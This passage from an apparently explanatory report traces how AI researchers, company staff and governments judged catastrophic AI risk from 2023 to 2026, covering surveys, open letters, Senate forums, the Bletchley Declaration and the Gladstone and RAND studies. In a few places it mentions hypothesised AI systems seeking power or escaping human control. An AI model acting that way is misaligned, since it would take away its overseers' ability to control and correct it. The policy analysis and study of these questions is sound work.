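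The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. Its threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the one behind Grace's 5%. It included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. The result is therefore compatible with O'Donovan and colleagues' finding that only about 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry.

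Company heads who give a number tend to give a higher one than the median researcher. At a public event in Washington in September 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put a 25% chance on AI going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10% or 20%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a figure, saying only that the risk is not zero. In Grace's 2023 survey, about one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 25% or more. Amodei's estimate would put him among the most worried tenth of his field, though his phrase is too loose for an exact comparison.

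Prominent people differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, about 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The estimates come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. Such lists add to the problem because they leave out researchers who would give an estimate such as 3% but take no part in that debate.

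### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a short statement called Pacing the Frontier. The signers note that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They write that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They therefore ask Washington to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

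Senior signers include Amodei and other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) made on the first day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signers' share of staff depends on who is counted. Google and Meta together employ more than 200,000 people, so the signers are well under 1% of the companies' combined workforce, but most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. If, say, 15,000 people at these companies build or study the most advanced models, the signers would be about 9% of them. That would be a large number for a public letter, but it is little evidence of what the other 91% believe.

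The letter is also vague about what the signers fear. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. thezvi, who writes the newsletter, supports the letter and thinks it attracted so many people partly because it does not spell out the existential threats. An engineer who expects human extinction could sign it, as could one who worries only about hacked power stations. The one-sentence statement of 2023 did name extinction, though it proposed no particular policy. Because the 2026 letter names a policy but not the danger, it is better evidence that staff want governments to be able to slow AI down than that staff think AI might kill everyone.

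The signers addressed a government because a company that slows down alone expects its competitors to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly agree progress may soon have to slow, but believe no single company can risk going first. The day after the letter appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

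### Whether developers gain from talk of danger

A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may please investors, and strict rules can hurt small competitors more than large ones. In July 2026 Amodei's warnings closely fitted Anthropic's commercial interests. Willison reports that shortly before the letter appeared, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, and called for a crackdown on large-scale "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. Anthropic sells access to some of the best models, so it would benefit from such a crackdown whether or not the danger is real.

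The usual reply is that many insiders speak out against their own interests. In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes. They gave few details, which would be expected if the agreements bound them, but also if they had little to reveal. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. These actions are stronger signs of sincere belief than a chief executive's interview.

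Most people probably sacrificed much less by signing Pacing the Frontier. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the head of the company, and the proposal would slow competitors as well. Still, nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names. Some of them presumably expected trouble at work, and none of them could gain a reputation for responsibility by signing anonymously.

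Anonymous surveys are a better test because researchers can use them to compare people with different incentives. If commercial interest produced the belief in danger, industry staff should be more worried than academics. AI Impacts found that both groups gave a median of at least 5%. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.57 out of 5 against 3.27), but only about 18 respondents were from industry.

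Academic research on the subject also has funders with a stake in it. Grace's surveys received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which also fund work on reducing AI risk. AI Impacts says much of the survey money goes to paying respondents, so that people with no interest in the subject will answer. It is reasonable to suspect a sales pitch when a chief executive gives a number on stage, but that does not explain why academics with nothing to sell, many of whom had hardly thought about the question, also answered 5%.

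## Open letters, Senate briefings and the Bletchley Declaration, 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave many officials their first direct experience of a capable AI system. Within a year, the heads of the leading AI companies had warned of human extinction, the UN Security Council had met to discuss AI, and 28 countries and the European Union had affirmed in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The British government changed most visibly. On 29 March 2023 it published a plan for AI which, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". In November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, although it still had no AI law.

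### Two open letters

In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted a public and verifiable pause covering all the main developers, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research or take existing products off the market. No leading company paused, and no government required one to.

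More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed the letter, but few came from the leading AI companies. The letter raised propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control of civilisation, so a signature does not show which of these the signer feared. The organisers also had to remove false names from the list.

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement of 30 May avoided some of these problems, because extinction was the only danger it named. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy. He said that a list of 30 possible policies "dilutes the message". His team first showed the statement to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just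 left Google so he could speak more freely. The statement then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed it.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact. Besides the company heads, the signers included senior executives at Microsoft and Google, professors at Chinese universities, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign.

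Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. He thought even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The list of signatories corrected that belief about researchers and executives, but it gave a worried politician little evidence that other politicians agreed. The signatories named by the Center for AI Safety include one sitting member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and one serving minister, Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

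Lieu had described himself as "freaked out by AI" four months earlier, in a newspaper article calling for regulation. A summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023) highlighted the dangers of self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. By November 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (2025), he was telling audiences that Congress had to deal with AI "that can destroy the world". Events in the spring of 2023 may have changed his mind, or he may have had the larger fear all along and chosen examples that newspaper readers would accept. Lieu was an unusual politician, as one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree.

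The statement had a clearer effect on how leaders spoke. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech the week before his summit, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk. If either leader had quoted the pause letter, they would also have had to explain why they rejected a pause.

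### Meetings with leaders and the Security Council

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May to discuss regulation. Later that month Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that Sunak referred to "superintelligent" AI in connection with such a meeting, and that Biden recalled an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". These remarks show that both leaders had heard of the risk, but not how likely they thought it was.

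Decision makers can also hear a warning without taking it in. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman one of his old remarks, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own worst nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. He said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", but only after another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear.

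Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI while at Camp David, and that it had given him plenty more to worry about. Biden had been discussing AI with experts for months by then, so the film is unlikely to explain the order, but it may have made their warnings easier to picture.

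On 18 July the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI, chaired by Britain. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told the members that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. His 2017 warning had been much milder. The outside speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng, who had signed the extinction statement, warned that people had not given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect humanity.

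The Russian delegate doubted that the Council should be discussing AI, and argued that specialists needed to study it first, perhaps for years. The meeting ended without a resolution, but all 15 members, including the United States, China and Russia, heard the warning together, so each knew that the others had heard it.

### How the US Senate taught itself

In the summer of 2023 four senators, Democrats Chuck Schumer (then the majority leader) and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, arranged three briefings on AI for the whole Senate. The third was classified, and was the first such briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. In the autumn the four held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed meetings at which senators moderated while experts debated each other. The senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, counted more than 150 expert participants.

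The first forum, on 13 September, brought together 31 people, including Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of the Writers Guild and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also attended, along with civil rights leaders and a few AI researchers. Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, who had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, were there too, and Bajraktari returned for the second forum.

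The eighth forum, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", was largely about catastrophic risk. Its guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the extinction statement, and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who considered such fears far-fetched. The ninth, on national security, touched on some of the same dangers. The other seven covered subjects such as innovation, jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. Roughly one or two of the nine forums therefore dealt with catastrophic risk, although it could have come up in any of them. Because the sessions were closed, the time spent on it can't be measured.

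Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the second forum, on innovation, with the investor Marc Andreessen and several company heads. He told the Washington Examiner that he tried to bring up superintelligence, but another speaker advised the group not to discuss it. This is Tegmark's account alone, and a session on innovation was an awkward place to raise the subject. But if an invited expert on existential risk was told this, a less confident guest would probably have stayed quiet.

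In a policy roadmap published in May 2024, the four senators listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought them together, after the effect on jobs, the application of existing laws and changes to national security. The phrase appears only once, and neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the roadmap's text.

The senators address the subject most directly in a paragraph about AGI. They observe that there is no widespread agreement on what AGI is, and ask Senate committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then design a suitable policy. This is a reasonable approach, and it shows that the senators still regarded the question as open.

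They are firmer about familiar threats. They accept that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, and propose that committees work out when an AI system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands for the government to classify it. They also want companies to test their systems and hold back any that fail to meet industry standards, and they ask committees to decide when testing before release should be compulsory. Nearly all of this is encouragement to committees, which were free to ignore it.

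A year of briefings had taught the senators about the dangers of AI, but the largest figure in their roadmap was for building more of it. They endorsed a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence, which came from the earlier commission on national security and was the roadmap's clearest request for money.

Many of the advances senators studied in 2023 were obsolete by 2026, and Congress paid little attention to AI afterwards until Anthropic announced its Mythos model, according to Raw Story's 2026 article *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. New senators have also joined since the forums. One of them, Andy Kim, told the site that in about a year and a half he had yet to see the chamber develop a deep understanding of what to do about AI.

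### Fellows in congressional offices

Congress has few technical staff of its own. Fellowships provide advisers who are in the office every day, whereas a briefing lasts only an afternoon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in government offices on fellowships since the 1970s. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a newer non-profit, places people who know about AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries while they work there.

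In October 2023 Politico reported that much of the money for Horizon's AI fellows came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on existential risk. Critics told Politico that the fellows served one school of thought, and feared they would steer Congress away from present harms such as discrimination and towards speculative disasters. They also argued that licensing powerful AI would protect established companies, and noted Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic and to OpenAI, which it had given $30 million in 2017.

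Horizon replied that it does not select fellows for their opinions on AI risk, and that the offices that host them decide what they work on. This answers the charge that fellows are secretly directed better than the charge that they are biased, because the people who apply for a foundation's fellowships may already tend to share its concerns. But senators who want help with AI have to get it from someone, and the technology companies employ far more lobbyists than Horizon has fellows.

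Evidence that the fellows changed any legislator's mind is hard to find. The congressional aide in Nathan and Hyams' interviews shows that one person in the right office can matter. But the Senate's roadmap contains little about catastrophe, which would be odd if the fellows had steered Congress as firmly as the critics feared. They may instead have influenced the wording of particular bills, where an outsider cannot easily separate their influence from that of other staff.

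### What governments affirmed at Bletchley

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Delegates agreed a declaration that opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". It then calls for work on fairness, privacy, bias and human rights before turning to "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day.

In its central sentence on risk, the Bletchley Declaration affirms the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This covers both a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon and a system that does damage nobody intended. A nearby sentence attributes the risks partly to misuse and partly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for loss of control. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of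 special concern, and adds that AI may amplify disinformation.

The declaration does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence", although Sunak had raised all three ideas in his speech the week before. It sets no threshold for "catastrophic" and does not estimate how likely such harm is, so a government that thought the chance was one in a million could honestly sign it. It does not mention military AI. The governments placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build frontier AI, but did not require them to do anything. The governments themselves promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety.

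The Bletchley Declaration carries weight because its signatories include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, as well as most of the large European countries. Before November, American and Chinese officials could each argue that the other country did not take the danger seriously. By signing, each government acknowledged in front of the other that catastrophic harm from AI was possible. This created a small amount of common knowledge, although a delegation may sign because the host worked hard on the text or because refusing would look worse.

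### A survey before and after ChatGPT

The best survey of officials' views from these months covers politicians who had no part in any of these meetings. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials of American counties, towns and townships, conducted in the spring of 2022 and again in May and June 2023. The polling organisation CivicPulse drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents and obtained 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second. Each wave put the same questions to different people, so the survey can show how the group's views changed but not which individuals changed their minds.

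| Share of local officials who | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Agreed, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Agreed, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expected AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expected it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose sharply, most of all among Republicans. Across both years of the survey, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, 64% weaker data security and 59% more political polarisation. Just over half expected it to harm American democracy.

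None of the 17 effects on the list was a catastrophe caused by AI. The closest was a higher probability of war between great powers, which 56% expected, while 24% answered "don't know". The results therefore could not distinguish officials who feared extinction from those who had never heard of the idea. The omission is surprising because the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks of that kind, funded the survey.

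Hatz and colleagues conclude that support for regulation rose after ChatGPT but expectations about specific effects did not change. The finding about expectations depends on their main analysis counting "don't know" answers as neutral. When a second analysis instead estimated what those people would have answered, the 2023 officials were significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. Answers about great-power war did not change significantly in either analysis. ChatGPT and the news that followed seem to have made local politicians more worried about AI in general and more willing to regulate it, but there is no sign that they came to expect a catastrophe.

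The survey cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letters and hearings, because its second wave ran while all of these were in the news. Some people may have answered before the extinction statement appeared and others after. Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that they had not learned much from the spring's warnings.

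The researchers also asked respondents to explain in their own words why they expected AI to be good or bad for the country up to 2100. Half the respondents first read a reminder that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100, but this had no significant effect on their answers. Sorting the explanations by whether they mention mass deaths or loss of control would show how many local officials thought of catastrophe without prompting, before and after ChatGPT's release.

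### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics in 2023 thought that the extinction warnings would do damage even if they were sincere. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists the present harms that worried these critics, including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers on the risks of language models had already argued, in reply to the pause letter, that the harm comes from what companies do with AI today, and that talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from the companies' responsibility for it.

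Vice President Harris took up part of this argument in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened. She accepted that AI might endanger humanity's existence, but asked whether losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm is not also "existential for him" when it happens to an old man. Her speech treated the present harms as equally serious. It also used "existential" so broadly that the word could mean almost any serious misfortune, which makes it harder to tell what an official who uses it believes.

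The Center for AI Safety had anticipated the objection, and in its press release it called addressing the harms people already suffer crucial. Signing a statement about extinction does not commit anyone to ignoring discrimination. But the critics' claim was about attention, which can shift regardless of what the signers intend.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms, in three experiments published in PNAS in 2025. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants in every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

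The experiments were large and preregistered, so they are good evidence that one worry does not displace the other in readers. They do not establish the same for governments. A person can hold both worries, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend that morning on hiring software. Headlines in an experiment also differ from months of news coverage and lobbying. The Senate's record nevertheless agrees with the experiments, since most of the forums and most of the roadmap dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and other immediate concerns.

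Another criticism is that warnings of extinction don't move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising every demographic group. Jobs and children worked best. The team, which includes professional campaigners, was arguing for a campaign on everyday harms. It also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Von der Leyen and Sunak were therefore probably not responding to public fear when they quoted the extinction statement in autumn 2023. The warning had reached them through scientists, company heads and advisers, and few voters would have noticed if they had dropped the subject.

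## Commissioned reports, leaders who turned away and the first laws, 2024 and 2025

Few voters had noticed the extinction warnings of 2023, so leaders could drop the subject with little political risk, and in early 2025 several did. The American vice president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. But in the same year, California and the European Union adopted rules requiring AI companies to manage dangers including loss of control, and New York passed a similar law. The US government had also paid for two studies of catastrophic risk, but neither led to much action.

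### The Gladstone report

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the US State Department invited bids for a report on the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives technical briefings to officials, won the $250,000 contract. Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024) reports that the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-founded the company, had been briefing the government since 2021. Officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team was responsible for them. If the brothers' account is right, these officials recognised the risk but did nothing because none of them saw it as their job, much as Nathan and Hyams' interviewees had described. The brothers eventually found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt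 with chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Gladstone's researchers worked for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in three countries, security experts and contacts at the frontier developers. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warned that states or criminals could turn AI into a weapon, perhaps after stealing it from an American company, and that developers could lose control of their own systems. Competition made both dangers worse, because companies expected rivals to overtake them if they slowed down to improve their security. In the worst case, the report warned, AI could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species".

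Gladstone proposed drastic remedies. The government would start with temporary safeguards and export controls, then train officials, plan for emergencies and pay for safety research. Congress would create an agency to license the most powerful models, and a treaty would extend the system abroad, with an international body to check that countries complied. Time reports that Gladstone also wanted Congress to outlaw training above a set level of computing power. It suggested that officials urgently consider banning anyone from publishing the weights of powerful models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), possibly with jail for offenders.

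Harris and colleagues based their limits on a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that matched the best existing one. Their example limits aimed to ensure that training a model equal to GPT-4 would take anyone at least 18 months, even on pessimistic assumptions. Regulators could choose another period, depending on how much warning emergency planners needed.

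Officials responded politely but made no commitments. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* quotes a White House spokesperson who praised President Biden's executive order on AI and urged Congress to legislate. A State Department official confirmed that the department had commissioned the report but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. The bureau had wanted the study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and the department did not answer when Time asked what it had decided. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, thought the proposed ban on large training runs was "extremely unlikely" to become policy without an outside shock.

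Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force before moving to a software company, called the risk of extinction "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*. But when the interviewer asked how AI could destroy humanity, he included people losing control of advanced systems among the dangers. He opposed heavy restrictions because other countries would keep building. He disagreed with Gladstone more about the remedy than about the danger, but he would have counted as a sceptic in a survey that covered only extinction.

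The report's best-known figure was its weakest part. Gladstone had asked experts at frontier developers for the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Krietzberg (2024), in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, found that only five to ten people had answered, and that one of the Harrises regarded the 20% as something of an anomaly. The report's 200 interviews therefore don't support the range. No such event occurred in 2024, but that was the likelier result even at 20%.

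Krietzberg also objected that Gladstone claimed to have evidence that very capable AI might seek power but did not examine it. Gladstone admits in the report that there is no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave either dangerously or safely, so it relies on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Zvi Mowshowitz already agreed with most of the report's conclusions, but in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) he thought it would fail to convince an informed sceptic, though its official backing might help newcomers take the subject seriously. He also found its limits on computing power too strict. A member of Gladstone's team replied that the numbers were only illustrations, a point that many readers had missed.

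Gladstone also had an interest in the outcome, because it sells briefings to officials and its plan recommended spending heavily on educating them. One of the three researchers, Mark Beall, left to start a political fund for AI safety, which launched the day the report came out. In June 2024 Gladstone AI (2024) began a new series of briefings with a guide for Congress. These interests gave officials who were already doubtful a reason to discount the warnings, though they don't make the warnings false.

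### An assessment required by law

Congress ordered the other study in December 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT's release. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which passed as part of a defence bill, directly addressed the problem the Harris brothers had met by making specific officials responsible for assessing such risks. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of threats to civilisation, with help from many other departments. The secretary must report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, but covers AI only under "emerging technologies".

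The department passed the work to RAND, a research organisation whose president by then was Jason Matheny, the former NSCAI commissioner. RAND's assessment appeared in late October 2024, some ten months after the legal deadline. Pielke (2024) reviewed it in *Global Existential Risks* about two weeks later.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an asteroid large enough to devastate the whole planet arrives about once in ten million years, and that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. The law called for an estimate for each threat where one was "reasonably feasible and credible", but the team gave none for AI. It called the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. It accepted that AI could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely, disrupt essential systems and possibly leave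 people without power over their own affairs.

The report is inconsistent about whether the danger is growing. Its summary says uncertainty makes any change hard to determine with confidence, but a table in a later chapter marks the risk from AI as "increasing", so an official could quote whichever suited their argument.

Willis and colleagues advised governments to plan for a threat once adequate evidence supported an assessment of it, and to fund research until then. That is sensible for volcanoes, which leave a geological record, but the evidence for AI risk might arrive only with the catastrophe. The team listed pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one way to reduce the risk. Under response and recovery, it wrote "not applicable" because nobody could say what form an AI disaster would take.

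Early attention went to other parts of the report. Pielke wrote mostly about its finding that climate change is not an existential risk. He praised RAND's independence and wanted a new assessment every year or two. The law does not require another until December 2033, a wait that matters little for the study of asteroids but is very long for AI. Congress required the government to assess the risk but did not require anyone to act on RAND's findings.

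### Senators, companies and a departing adviser

In April 2024 four senators, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King, proposed federal oversight of the most advanced future models. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* calls it the first plan in Congress to deal only with extreme risks. The senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks, all of which require a human attacker. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) urged them to add the danger that people would be unable to control the systems. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation that Soares leads.)

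In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Romney said a law was unlikely that year because Congress moved "as slow as molasses". In December the group, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a review office in the Department of Commerce (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The sponsors evidently thought that even a bill about mass-casualty weapons would do better if its name presented it as a way to beat China. The bill did not pass, and Romney retired from the Senate a few weeks after introducing it.

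Companies made their main promise at the second international summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can support such a promise even if they disagree about whether major risks are near, since it takes effect only if a danger appears. That made the promise easy to sign, so signing it is weak evidence of how likely a company thinks a catastrophe is.

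Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a much more personal warning in January 2025, three days before leaving his job. He telephoned the journalists who write Axios' *Behind the Curtain* to say that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether China or America prevailed. He feared the spread of very lethal weapons, mass unemployment and an "avalanche of misinformation", and wanted President Trump to seek a global agreement with Xi Jinping. He said he was not "an AI doomer". Sullivan had access to the country's secrets and no election to fight, so the warning is good evidence of what he believed, but he gave it too late to do much about the risks himself.

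### Paris, February 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series begun at Bletchley. He said he was there to discuss AI opportunity, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Other leaders had turned to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, who had read the extinction statement to the European Parliament in 2023, promised to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe.

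About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance had objected to excessive regulation, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain refused because it did not want to annoy Washington. The refusals are poor evidence of how either government viewed catastrophic risk, because the declaration was mainly about access to AI, jobs and energy use.

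Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

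### Why leaders turned away

Some of the new American officials did not believe the more extreme forecasts. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid leap to godlike AI had proved wrong. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, admitted that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work, and called for research on controlling them. The Federation of American Scientists judged that the administration "clearly recognizes" the national security risks, and praised the plan's proposals on biological and cyber threats. In their speeches, officials had mostly stopped mentioning extinction and loss of control, but they still discussed dangers that resemble familiar ones.

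Rivalry with China gave leaders a reason to hurry even if they recognised the risk. Just Security, a law and policy website, found concern about China in nearly every submission to the Action Plan that it examined. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in its submission, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had come out on the day of Trump's inauguration. Talk of rivals may also crowd out talk of catastrophe. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) labelled the themes in 25 American texts by officials, experts and journalists and counted how often two themes occurred together. In this small sample, militarisation occurred with adversaries 18 times and never with catastrophe, while control occurred with catastrophe 41 times.

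Rivalry with China cannot explain the timing, however, because Biden's officials were just as preoccupied with it. They told Axios privately that every decision was meant to stop China from getting ahead, and that "nothing else matters", but the same administration signed the Bletchley Declaration and set up the AI Safety Institute. DeepSeek made the rivalry feel more urgent, but Trump's party had promised to repeal Biden's order six months before DeepSeek released its R1 model.

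Industry pressure fits the timing better. The investor Marc Andreessen, who had called his talks with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying", helped with Trump's transition, and Axios reported that the new president was letting technology executives help staff his government. The companies' public requests had also changed. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Other companies had never wanted such rules. An IBM executive told one of Schumer's forums that AI was not an existential risk and needed no licensing, and Roll Call reports that IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023.

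But industry was divided over safety rules. In Paris, Vance warned that when a big established company asks for such rules, governments should ask whether they would mainly benefit the company. He was siding with investors and smaller firms against the executives who had signed the extinction statement. It is hard to tell whether industry figures changed politicians' beliefs or gained influence because politicians already agreed with them. American policy probably turned when it did because the government changed, along with the people who had access to it, though most of the public argument was about the race with China. In Britain and France, the wish for investment probably mattered more than either factor.

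### From SB 1047 to SB 53

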